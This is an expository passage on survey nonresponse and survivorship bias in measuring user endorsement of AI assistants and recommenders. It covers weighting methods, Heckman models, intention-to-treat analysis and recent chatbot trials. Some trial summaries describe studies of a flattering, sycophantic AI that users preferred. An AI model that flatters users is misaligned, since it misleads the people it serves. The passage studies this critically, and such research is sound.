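An endorsement survey that asks people to look back over several months includes only current users who have been there long enough to do so. Leaving out newer users is enough to overturn the reassuring result.

Suppose the developer in the same model cuts quality for the low segment from 0.25 to 0.05 and changes nothing for the high segment, so no user benefits. The figures below compare the steady states before and after the cut. They are calculated from Ma's model with *α* = 1/4, and Ma does not report them.

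| Users counted | Average quality before | Average quality after |
|---|---|---|
| New arrivals | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Everyone present | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| Stayed at least one period | 0.645 | 0.640 |
| Stayed at least two periods | 0.660 | 0.661 |
| Stayed at least five periods | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Stayed at least ten periods | 0.716 | 0.729 |

The cut looks better the longer users must have stayed to be counted. Among everyone present, the experience effect is −0.050 and the composition effect is +0.029, so the average falls. Among users who have stayed at least five periods, the experience effect is −0.025, because few low-segment users last that long even before the cut. The composition effect is +0.035, because the low segment's share of this group falls from 12.5 to 7.5 percent, so the average rises.

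The same survey would discourage the developer from making improvements. If the developer instead raised quality for the low segment from 0.25 to 0.40, the average among everyone present would rise to 0.647, but the average among those who had stayed five periods would fall from 0.688 to 0.685. It would fall because more low-segment users would stay long enough to be counted, and they would still be served less well than the others. The developer would have to raise their quality to about 0.48 before the five-period average returned to 0.688. A team that made small changes and kept those that raised the score would serve the low segment worse and worse.

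Even the result for everyone present assumes that the same people keep arriving however badly the service treats them. Some might hear about the bad treatment and stay away. If the cut also reduced arrivals from the low segment by more than about 17 percent, the average among everyone present would end up above the original 0.625.

These calculations treat the quality a user receives as her endorsement, and they assume that everyone who qualifies for the survey answers it. The gain of about 0.01 is so small that a real survey would need thousands of answers to detect it. But small gains can add up over repeated selection, and the effect can be much larger when leaving is more closely tied to discontent, as in the 1,000-user example.

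### Lost users and lost revenue

Users pay, so a company has an obvious reason not to drive them away. In the example above, the number of users falls by 5 percent, from 7.11 to 6.74 units. If each user brings in the same revenue, few companies would accept that loss to gain one point in a survey. Version B in the 1,000-user example would be an even worse trade, since it keeps 630 users while version A keeps 820. A company that watches its subscriptions closely would probably reject both changes, regardless of its survey results.

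This is a strong check on losing large numbers of paying customers, but it can fail in several ways. Every answer from an AI assistant uses computing power, so some users, particularly those on free plans, may cost the company more than they bring in. Ma notes that a company seeking revenue "might forgo unprofitable users". If those users are also the least satisfied, losing them raises both the company's profit and its score.

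Revenue also doesn't protect a minority if the majority grows. In the earlier calculation with two groups, the version that raised one group's error rate to 50 percent also increased the total number of users from 10,000 to 22,000. The company would see higher revenue and better average performance, even though the average newcomer was worse off.

The warning can also come late. In Ma's case, the number of users rises for two periods after the change and then falls. A fast-growing product may gain so many new users that nobody notices who is leaving. The team responsible for the survey score may also not be responsible for revenue, so a small loss of users may not count against the version that caused it.

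A developer can build the check into its optimization by rewarding retention as well as satisfaction. This penalizes losing users, but it also rewards keeping them by other means. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe optimizing Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for a weighted combination of signals that included whether users returned. In their simulations, optimizing only for users' agreement produced 95 percent of the improvement in predicted retention that the full combination did. Users also wrote less and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

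### Evidence from live products

There is no known public case of an AI assistant's satisfaction score rising because discontented users left. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers rarely publish their survey scores together with figures on who left, and a developer whose score was rising would have little reason to look for the cause.

The nearest thing to a live test of optimizing on survey answers is a video recommender that learns from users' answers to questionnaires, described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). In a live comparison with the existing system, satisfied answers increased, dissatisfied answers decreased, and seven-day retention improved. If the new system had raised its score mainly by driving people out, retention should have fallen. But seven days gives users little time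 to leave, and the total can improve despite losses in one group, as it did in the music model.

The results for Ash also give no sign that optimization drove users away. Before releasing a new version, Zhu and colleagues tested it by simulating how the same 1,500 real conversations would continue. Because the set of users was fixed, this test couldn't show whether a version changes who stays. They also ran a live comparison, which can show this, and the new version significantly improved long-term retention. The company was optimizing partly for retention, so the result shows that a developer can reduce the loss of users, but not that one optimizing only for a survey score would do so. Ash was not optimized on a survey. Zhu and colleagues write that they could not track users' symptoms by questionnaire at that scale, partly because of the burden on users and partly because of bias from those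 who drop out.

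## Weighting the answers to stand for the silent

Pollsters give extra weight to some answers to make up for similar people who didn't respond. If students rarely answer a survey about an AI assistant, the developer can count each student's answer several times. Google, TikTok and Meta have used versions of this method to train recommender systems on survey answers. Weighting can remove the bias from unequal response rates under conditions that are hard to check, but it can't account for users who have stopped using the assistant.

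### How weighting works

Suppose 500 programmers and 500 students use an assistant, and 80 percent of the programmers and 40 percent of the students endorse their use, so the true endorsement rate is 60 percent. When the developer surveys everyone, 10 percent of the programmers and 4 percent of the students answer, regardless of what they think of the assistant. That gives 50 answers from programmers, 40 of them favorable, and 20 from students, 8 of them favorable. The raw score is 48 out of 70, or 68.6 percent.

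Post-stratification averages the answers within each group, then weights each average by the group's true share of the population and adds the results. Here that gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40, or 60 percent, which is correct. The developer needs some answers from every group and has to know how many users belong to each, including those who didn't answer.

Post-stratification becomes difficult when many characteristics matter. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, many with no respondents. Inverse-propensity weighting instead estimates each user's probability of responding and weights each respondent by one divided by that probability. A programmer's answer counts for 10 people and a student's for 25, so the favorable answers represent 40 × 10 + 8 × 25 = 600 of the 1,000 people. The result matches post-stratification because everyone in a group has the same chance of responding.

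The reason it works takes only a line of algebra. As before, let y be a user's endorsement and ρ her response propensity, and let R be 1 if she answers and 0 if she doesn't. With N users:

weighted mean = (1 / N) × sum of (R × y / ρ)

Over many repetitions of the survey, R averages ρ, so each user's term averages ρ × y / ρ, which is y, and the weighted mean is right on average. A student with a 4 percent chance of answering appears in one survey out of 25 on average, and she counts 25 times when she does. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes little difference in a large sample.

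*Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) uses the same estimator for a matching service and gives two conditions for it to be unbiased: the propensities must be correct, and every relevant case must have some chance of being observed. A developer has to estimate the propensities from its records, so in practice the answers must be missing at random, meaning that among users with identical records, endorsers and non-endorsers are equally likely to answer. The second condition fails for users who have no chance of answering, such as those who have opted out of surveys, and weighting can't correct for their absence because they never give an answer to weight.

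*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of researchers, illustrates how analysts estimate people's propensity to respond. The survey team had records of everyone it contacted, including each person's field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier use of AI. The analysis fits a separate statistical model in each field to predict who responded, and weights the respondents so that they resemble the full list on all these measures. The weighting assumes that respondents and nonrespondents with similar records would have given similar answers. An AI developer has far more detailed records of its users, but the extra detail helps only if it accounts for the link between users' opinions and whether they respond.

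### Google's two-headed network

In 2020, Google's researchers applied inverse-propensity weighting to the satisfaction model described earlier. Satisfied users answered the surveys more often, so a model trained on the raw answers learned mostly from them.

Christakopoulou and colleagues gave the model's neural network two outputs, called heads. The satisfaction head predicts the rating a user would give and is trained only on surveys that users answered. The response head predicts whether the user would answer and is trained on every survey shown. Both use the same numerical description of the user, the item and the context. In training, each error in predicting a rating counts in proportion to one divided by the predicted chance that the user would answer, so errors on ratings from people who seldom reply count more.

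The response head was difficult to train because its training data had about 49 unanswered surveys for every answered one. The researchers discarded most of the unanswered surveys so that there were equal numbers of each, then rescaled the head's predictions to match the real response rate. It learned much faster this way and predicted more accurately.

They also clipped the weights, because a user with a tiny predicted chance of answering would otherwise get a huge weight. The largest weight allowed was one divided by the 25th percentile of predicted response rates, and the smallest was one divided by the 75th. For example, if those percentiles were 1 and 3 percent, every weight would lie between 33 and 100, and a user with a 0.1 percent chance of answering would count as 100 people instead of 1,000. Christakopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that clipping gives up some of the correction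 to get steadier results.

In a live test, they sorted users' browser cookies into random buckets and ranked the buckets by response rate. The weighted model reduced "unsatisfying engagement" overall compared with an unweighted one, and the reduction was much larger where response rates were lowest. In the group with the highest rates, where users answered between 2.6 and 4.8 percent of surveys, unsatisfying engagement rose slightly. The weighting may explain this rise, since it gives less influence to the people who answer most. The buckets separate willing from unwilling users only roughly, because they were random and some of the difference in their response rates is luck.

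Christakopoulou and colleagues don't define unsatisfying engagement, so it is unclear how much it depends on users who volunteer an opinion. Their offline test does depend on those users, because it compares predicted ratings with real ones, which only respondents gave. The weighted model made smaller errors for users who were unlikely to respond, but the test could measure those errors only for the few who did.

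### TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a similar correction at TikTok. The app occasionally inserts a survey between videos, asking whether the user liked a recent video or whether it was suitable for the platform. A "survey-submit model" estimates the probability that each user will answer, relying heavily on how often they have done so before. Each answer then gets a weight of one divided by that probability.

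Yu and colleagues tested how well the resulting model distinguished videos that users said they disliked from the rest. They used AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen disliked video above a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Weighting raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer. But after the researchers improved the network's design in other ways, weighting raised the overall AUC only from 0.7720 to 0.7722. Weighting may still have improved predictions for people who never answer, but this test, like Google's, couldn't detect that because it included only people who did.

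In live tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44 percent, and the share calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53 percent. When Yu and colleagues weighted the sexual-content measure, it fell by 3.9 percent, and they took the larger fall as confirmation that the method works. This confirmation is weak because the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and measurement. If that model underestimates how likely a group is to answer, training will favor that group and the weighted measure will exaggerate the benefit.

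After TikTok launched its survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent. These figures are a useful check because people can report or dislike a video without getting a survey. But they too come from users who choose to express an opinion, so they leave out someone who silently skips bad videos for a month and then deletes the app.

Meta uses this approach for Reels, Facebook's short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen users how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, but does not explain how it calculates the weights. It then trains a small model on the answers, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. This lets Meta use a few thousand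 answers a day to estimate responses for videos and users that the survey never reached.

In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Engagement and retention also improved, and the retention gain is harder to dismiss because retention includes people who never answer surveys. Meta lists two remaining problems, among others: reducing bias in how it samples and delivers surveys, and serving people with little usage history. Weighting is also least reliable for these light users because a response model has little data on them.

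*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a recommender that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trains on questionnaire answers without weighting them. The questionnaire appears on about 0.5 percent of video views and users click on fewer than 2 percent of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which ensures that they have seen enough to judge but excludes anyone who skips the video at once. Weighting could correct for unequal response among people who saw the questionnaire, but it couldn't recover the opinions of those who skipped too soon to see it, who probably liked the video least.

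### When the answer affects who responds

Google's and TikTok's weights leave some error if the answers are missing not at random. To remove that error, an analyst has to assume something about the missing answers that the survey data cannot confirm.

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known correction of this kind in the 1970s. His model describes each person's opinion and her willingness to respond, and allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. She answers if her willingness passes a threshold. If the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, then:

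respondents' mean = population mean + *r* × *s* × *λ*

Here *r* is the correlation, *s* is the standard deviation of the unrecorded influences on opinion, and *λ* depends only on the response rate. The value of *λ* is 1.755 when 10 percent of people answer, 1.159 when 30 percent do, and 0 when everyone does.

Suppose a developer asks users to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and sends a reminder to a random half of them. Without the reminder, 10 percent answer and their average rating is 6.76. With it, 30 percent answer and their average is 6.16. The averages differ by 0.60 and so do the two values of *λ*, so *r* × *s* must be 1. Subtracting the corresponding *λ* from either average gives a population mean of 5.0.

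The calculation depends on the reminder, which must change who answers without changing what anyone would say. Without something like it, an analyst can still fit Heckman's model, as Zhang and colleagues did with other predictors of who returned to their Character.AI study. But if every recorded influence on who answers is also related to opinion, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. That assumption matters even with a reminder, because the developer has average answers only at response rates of 10 and 30 percent and has to extrapolate to 100 percent. If it instead drew a straight line through those two averages, it would estimate a population mean of 4.1, even though both methods fit the averages exactly.

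Morandi and Viswanathan, the Cisco researchers, try to correct thumbs ratings of AI responses for the same problem. Their method sorts conversations by topic and estimates three things for each: the share of responses that are satisfactory, the chance that a satisfactory response gets a rating, and the chance that an unsatisfactory one does. But the data for each topic show only how many responses were rated and how many of those ratings were positive. Two numbers can't determine three unknowns, so countless combinations of estimates fit the data equally well.

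Version A's developer has the same difficulty, since its counts fit many different endorsement rates. One more fact would settle it:

true odds of endorsement = odds among respondents × (non-endorsers' response rate / endorsers' response rate)

If the developer knew that non-endorsers were half as likely to answer, it could multiply the odds of endorsement in its survey, 54 to 14, by 0.5. This gives 1.93 to 1, or 65.9 percent endorsement, which is correct for the users who stayed.

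Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing fact as a rough guess. Their Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range using the data. They assume that about 7 percent of satisfactory responses get a rating and that unsatisfactory ones are about 2.5 times as likely to get one, with wide margins around both figures. They make no definite assumption about the share of responses that are satisfactory.

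They tested the method on the simulated feedback described earlier, in which GPT-4's scores serve as the truth. They sorted the 20,000 responses by topic and dropped about half because they had no clear group. In the main test, unsatisfactory responses were up to 10 times as likely as satisfactory ones to get a rating, depending on the topic.

| Method | Estimated share of satisfactory responses | Error in points |
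|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | 0 |
| Raw average of ratings | 26.2% | 36 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | 25 |
| Four Bayesian models without outside knowledge | 30.0% to 84.7% | 22 to 33 |
| Bayesian model with outside knowledge | 54.8% | 8 |

Weighting by topic removed less than a third of the error because it could not correct for the difference between happy and unhappy users within a topic. Outside knowledge made a large difference. The informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points when the researchers varied the maximum ratio between the two response chances from 1 to 30.

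The informed model's error was 12.5 points when happy and unhappy users were equally likely to respond, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. The raw average was off by only 2.5 points, and weighting by topic by 0.2. A developer could make a larger mistake by using the ratio of 2.5 for an endorsement survey in which satisfied users answer more often, as in Google's data. Applying that ratio to version A's 68 answers would give 90.6 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 79.4 percent.

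Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the ratio by counting thumbs-down and thumbs-up clicks and assuming that about half of all responses are satisfactory. If there are twice as many thumbs-down clicks, the ratio is 2. They argue that the guess about quality does little harm, since assuming 30 percent instead would give a ratio of about 0.9 and assuming 70 percent would give about 4.7, both close to the range their model allows. But putting either ratio back into the odds formula returns the percentage that was assumed, so the counts can't be used to determine which guess is right. The researchers also recommend checking the result against a small set of interactions that people have judged, which would add information the counts lack. For an endorsement survey, those judgments would have to come from the silent users.

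In 50 repetitions of the main test, the model's 95 percent range always included the true figure, but the range was typically 40 points wide. A developer could use the model to discover that a score of 26 percent is far too low, but not to choose between versions A and B, which differ by 5 points.

### Copied answers and silence

A developer could skip surveys and learn from what users do with an assistant's responses. If someone copies an answer into a document, she probably found it useful. But a response that nobody copies may also have been useful, so the developer still has to guess what users thought of it.

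*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses, on user actions such as copying. The paper notes that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A developer that treated every uncopied response as a failure would train its assistant to favor reference material over good conversation.

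In their model, a user copies a response only if she likes it and is also inclined to act. If she doesn't copy it, she may have liked it but not been inclined to act, disliked it but been inclined to act, or disliked it and not been inclined to act. The method estimates the probability of each case and counts the response partly as a success and partly as a failure.

Suppose a user has a 60 percent chance of liking a response and, in casual conversation, copies only 20 percent of the responses they like. They copy 12 percent of all responses and like another 48 percent without copying them, so an uncopied response has a 48 / 88, or 55 percent, chance of having been liked. If they copied 90 percent of the factual answers they liked, an uncopied factual answer would have a 6 / 46, or 13 percent, chance of having been liked.

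Wang and colleagues prove that the training is unbiased if these probabilities are right. As with thumbs ratings, the data alone can't show whether they are. A copying rate of 12 percent could mean that users like 60 percent of responses and copy a fifth of those, or that they like 20 percent and copy three fifths of those.

They tested the method on three public collections of rated responses by hiding the ratings and simulating which responses users would act on. In the HelpSteer collection, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 11.8 percent of the variation in the true preferences. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting explained 5.5 percent, because it still treated silence as dislike. The new method explained 31.1 percent. On the other two collections, weighting did slightly better than no correction, and the new method again did best. Weighting can therefore make a model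 worse if it corrects for who responds but still counts silence as dislike.

Treating copied responses as a sign of satisfaction draws on every conversation, not just the few that end in a rating. But copying shows at most that a response was useful at the time. A student who copies an essay from the assistant and later regrets it is still counted as satisfied. The approach also leaves out students who have already cancelled their subscriptions.

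### Perfect weights and the users who left

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-user example somehow learned that 10 percent of remaining endorsers and 5 percent of remaining non-endorsers answer its survey. It could then weight each endorser's answer by 10 and each non-endorser's by 20. For version A, the 54 endorsers and 14 non-endorsers who answered would then count as 540 and 280, which are the numbers who stayed. For version B, the same weights recover the 495 endorsers and 135 non-endorsers who stayed.

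| | Version A | Version B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement among all users | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| Raw survey score | 79.4% | 88.0% | +8.6 |
| Score with perfect weights for nonresponse | 65.9% | 78.6% | +12.7 |

The weights bring both scores closer to the truth but make the comparison between the versions worse. Version B now appears to lead by 12.7 points instead of 8.6. The raw scores were both so high that they had little room to differ, and correcting for nonresponse lowers A's score more than B's. The weighted scores still reflect the effect of B driving away 70 percent of its non-endorsers, which these weights do not correct. A developer using them would therefore be more confident in choosing the wrong version.

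Weights that also accounted for leaving would solve the problem in principle. Under version A, a non-endorser has a 3.5 percent chance of both staying and answering, so her answer should count for about 29 people. Under version B, her chance is 1.5 percent, so it should count for about 67. These weights would give scores of 60 percent for A and 55 percent for B. But the developer can't calculate them, because it knows only that 820 people stayed with A and 630 with B, not how many of those who left were non-endorsers.

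An AI company could try to predict who leaves, as Google predicted who would answer. Its logs cover everyone who started, so it could estimate each user's chance of staying from her first week of use, multiply that by her chance of answering, and weight her answer by one divided by the product. It would need a separate estimate for each version of the assistant, since the versions lose different kinds of users. The result would be right only if users with similar first weeks were equally likely to stay whether or not they came to endorse their use. This is a strong assumption, because disappointment with an assistant is an obvious reason to quit and may not show in the first week.

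Weighting also fails if every user of a certain kind has left. If every student who decides to write her own essays cancels immediately, giving the remaining students more weight only adds approval from people who disagree with those who left. Without further assumptions, the developer could only calculate bounds on the true endorsement rate.

### Optimizing a weighted score

A response model that is accurate enough for an occasional report may not be accurate enough for a score that a developer optimizes. If a user's true chance of responding is ρ and the model's estimate is ρ̂, she counts on average as ρ / ρ̂ people, so someone twice as likely to answer as the model predicts counts double. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) derives the equivalent result for a recommender, where the bias of the weighted estimate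 depends on the gap between true and estimated propensities.

A product change can widen that gap. Suppose that after an update to version A, 12 percent of endorsers respond instead of 10. Nobody's opinion changes, and the developer keeps its old weights. The endorsers' answers now represent 648 people instead of 540, and the weighted score rises from 65.9 to 69.8 percent. Re-estimating the response model after each update would help only if the developer could use its records to tell endorsers from non-endorsers.

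A team that keeps the versions with the highest weighted scores will tend to collect gains of this kind, because the weights have already removed the shifts that the response model predicts correctly. Weighting is still worth doing. In the earlier example of choosing between versions, it would reduce the share of an expected gain due to composition effects from 80 percent to 50 percent if it removed three quarters of their variance. But this assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated to what the team changes. A training algorithm that tries thousands of small changes could find the ones that make satisfied users answer more often than predicted, and these would earn the same reward as real improvements.

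Large weights also make a score noisier. Suppose 99 respondents have a weight of 10 and one, whom the model considered very unlikely to answer, has a weight of 1,000. She supplies half of the total weight, so the score moves by 50 points depending on her answer alone. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

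For these 100 respondents, it comes to about 4. Even the ideal weights for version B, which account for both leaving and nonresponse, would reduce its 56 answers to the equivalent of about 28.

Noise matters more when a developer compares many versions, because the version with the highest score often got it by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, all with a true endorsement rate of 60 percent, and gets 100 equally weighted answers about each. The highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. If uneven weights make each sample only as precise as 25 equally weighted answers, it will be about 18 points too high on average.

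Clipping reduces this noise, as Google's researchers intended. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* proposes a gentler method that blends each estimated propensity with a single value for the whole collection, and shows that this can also reduce bias if that value is well chosen. Both methods reduce the weight of the users least likely to answer. With the invented limits used above for Google's system, someone with a 0.1 percent chance of answering gets a weight of 100 when she needs 1,000, so on average she counts as a tenth of a person. A developer optimizing the clipped score would gain ten times as much from pleasing a correctly weighted user as from pleasing her.

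## Comparing everyone who was assigned, including those who left

A developer can't weight survey answers to represent the people who left, because it doesn't know how many of them were discontented. But if it assigned people to versions at random, the groups were roughly alike at the start. Suppose the developer in the 1,000-user example recruited 2,000 people and randomly assigned 1,000 to version A and 1,000 to version B. Both groups began with roughly the same mix of students and programmers, enthusiasts and skeptics. By the time of the survey, 820 people remain in one group and 630 in the other, and the two groups are no longer alike.

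An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were at the start. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting randomized trials, says the analysis must include every randomized participant and keep each one in her assigned group. In medical trials, patients who stop taking their pills or switch to another treatment still count in their original group, because people who stop often differ from people who continue. Likewise, someone assigned to version B who uses a menu to switch back to an older model still counts as a version B user. The developer learns what happens, on average, to people who are given B instead of A.

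### Outcomes that exist for everyone

Intention-to-treat analysis can be applied directly to retention. The logs record whether each of the 2,000 people still uses the assistant, so the developer can report that B lowers retention from 82 to 63 percent. The analysis also works for the number of conversations, because the correct count for someone who left is zero from then on.

The same approach fails for anything that exists only when a person uses the product. *How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. A user who never opens the app has spent zero minutes in it, but the app has no opening time for that user. In one experiment with notifications, many measures of the app's speed changed, although the experiment had nothing to do with speed. They changed because the notifications affected which people opened the app,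 and so whose phones Snap timed.

As with the opening time, no number is automatically right for someone who didn't answer the endorsement question. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial for people who review medical trials, separates two principles of intention to treat, which are to analyze people as assigned and to measure the outcome for everyone randomized. The developer can satisfy the first by keeping good records, but is far from satisfying the second when almost 94 percent of the 2,000 people give no answer.

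Random assignment therefore doesn't fix the survey comparison. Filling in the missing answers doesn't fix it either, unless the developer has good grounds for the values it uses. If it gave every nonrespondent the average answer of their group's respondents, it could call the result an intention-to-treat analysis of all 2,000 people, but the scores would still be 79.4 and 88.0 percent. *Including all individuals is not enough* (White, Carpenter and Horton, 2012) compares methods by how plausible their assumptions are as well as by how many people they include. *Strategy for intention to treat analysis in randomised trials* (White, Horton and colleagues, 2011) recommends basing the main analysis on a plausible assumption about the missing data, then including all participants in further analyses that test how much the result depends on that assumption.

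Snap's researchers suggest a simple warning sign: a difference between the groups in the share of users with a recorded value. They tested for this in 11 speed measures across 61 experiments that had changed how many days people used Snapchat. In more than a fifth of those experiments, most of the measures failed the test.

A developer should run this test at every stage where users can drop out before answering. In the invented example, 6.8 percent of version A's users answer and 5.6 percent of version B's do. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap that small often arises by chance, so the test would not detect a difference. The gap in retention, 82 percent against 63 percent, is far too large to be due to chance.

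### Missing answers in recent AI trials

Academic researchers and AI companies now run randomized trials in which people use a chatbot, or give one up, for days or weeks. These trials lose far fewer people than a survey inside a product does, but the people running them still have to decide how to handle dropouts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomized 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or, as a control, for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants. People in the 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the control group, by a tenth of a standard deviation.

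In the 14-day group, 263 of 306 people (85.9 percent) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3 percent) in the control group. The 14-day group had to give up more but was more likely to finish, probably because of the money. Everyone could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys, but people in the 14-day group also got $80 for staying off AI, while those in the control group got $5.71 for their single day. The researchers had chosen a one-day control partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

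Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers with a statistical model that uses each person's available answers, including those from earlier surveys. The model assumes that answers are missing at random, which would be false if, for example, people who joined in good spirits had a miserable second week and stopped responding. Another analysis, which reweighted the people who finished, gave similar results but depends on the same assumption.

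Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made the same assumption in a three-week trial. They assigned people either to a control group with no AI or to discuss personal problems with an AI that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. In the AI groups, 15.7 percent of people dropped out, compared with 10 percent in the control group.

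We can learn little about AI from this difference, because the AI groups had to hold 12 conversations to finish, while the control group only had to complete two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout across conditions. Their published test statistic and p-value match a comparison of three groups, presumably the three AI versions, so the test probably leaves out the control group. It does cover the trial's main comparison, between the flattering and neutral versions.

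Some researchers leave out the people who stopped. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They analyzed the 155 who finished, as they had announced in advance. Announcing the plan shows that they didn't choose it to suit the results, but it doesn't correct for the 28 people who are missing. About 12 of them were in the Replika group and 16 in the word-game group, and most dropped out within two weeks.

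The trial closest to an endorsement survey is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for some participants, had a summary of a personal questionnaire for others, and had no personal information for the rest. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they regretted the information they had shared and their decisions during the study. Neither personalized chatbot led to significantly more or less regret than the one with no personal information.

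Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them. Anyone who quit because they regretted what they had told the chatbot was never asked about it. But dropout rates were similar across the three groups, and the loss of only about 10 percent of participants limits how much this could distort the results.

### Why paid participants don't churn like customers

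Trials like these pay people to stay, so they are a poor guide to how many of a developer's customers would leave and what they would think. Guingrich and Graziano told participants that they might have to leave the study if they did their daily task on fewer than four days in a week, and paid a bonus of up to $10 a week for doing it more often. Among the people who finished, those assigned to Replika chatted with it on an average of 6.60 days a week, and those assigned to word games played on 6.62. People would be unlikely to do two such different activities about equally often if they were free to stop, so the payments and reminders probably account for much of the use.

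Dropping out of a trial also isn't the same as giving up a product. One participant may quit because the surveys bore her but keep using ChatGPT every day, while another may dislike the chatbot but finish for the bonus. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day's session, whatever the reason, whereas a customer who skips a day can return the next.

Paying people keeps discontented users in the sample, so researchers can see how a chatbot affects people who would otherwise have abandoned it. This is a good way to find out whether flattery is harmful over three weeks, but it gives little evidence about who would still be using a flattering assistant after three months. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AI versions, and 54.6 percent said they would most want to continue with the flattering one. If a real product adopted that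 style, some of the other 45.4 percent might leave, and a later survey would mostly reach people who like flattery.

### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

The people missing from a trial can also be the product's most enthusiastic users. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools. That August it began a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Each programmer listed her planned tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones she could use AI for.

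The raw results now suggested that AI saved time. Tasks with AI took 18 percent less time among the returning programmers and 4 percent less among the new ones, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity, mainly because of the programmers and tasks that were missing.

More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20 hours. Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none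 of those tasks.

Programmers who refuse to join or withhold a task do so before random assignment, so the comparison is still fair, but it covers less enthusiastic programmers and less suitable tasks. Abandoning a task after assignment makes the comparison unfair, because the abandoned tasks come mostly from one group. METR considers this last problem less severe than the first two. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. It also thinks the selection affects a minority of programmers and tasks but may exclude the most active users of AI.

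A company that tried to measure its assistant's value by withholding it from a random group of users would face the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so someone who would have wanted $200 is missing from their results. This bias is the opposite of version B's, because the missing people value the product most. METR is considering assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks but would probably lead more people to refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

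### Four kinds of user

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting people into groups, called principal strata, by what they would do under each treatment, including the one they didn't get. For a trial where the outcome is survival, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* lists four groups: people who would survive either way, those who would survive only with the treatment, those who would survive only without it, and those who would die either way. Survey users can be sorted similarly, by whether they would answer under both versions, only under A, only under B, or under neither.

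A user's stratum doesn't depend on which version she gets, so, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, it can be treated like a characteristic recorded before the trial, and the users within each stratum are still randomly assigned to a version. If the developer could identify the users who would answer under both versions, it could compare their answers fairly.

To see the strata in the 1,000-user example, suppose that 50 people would endorse version A but not version B, and that nobody else's opinion depends on the version. Suppose also that anyone who would answer under B would also answer under A. The earlier rates of staying and answering then give the following breakdown for each 1,000 people.

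| Would answer under | Users | Endorse version A | Endorse version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 56.25 | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Version A only | 11.75 | 31.9% | 0% |
| Version B only | 0 | – | – |
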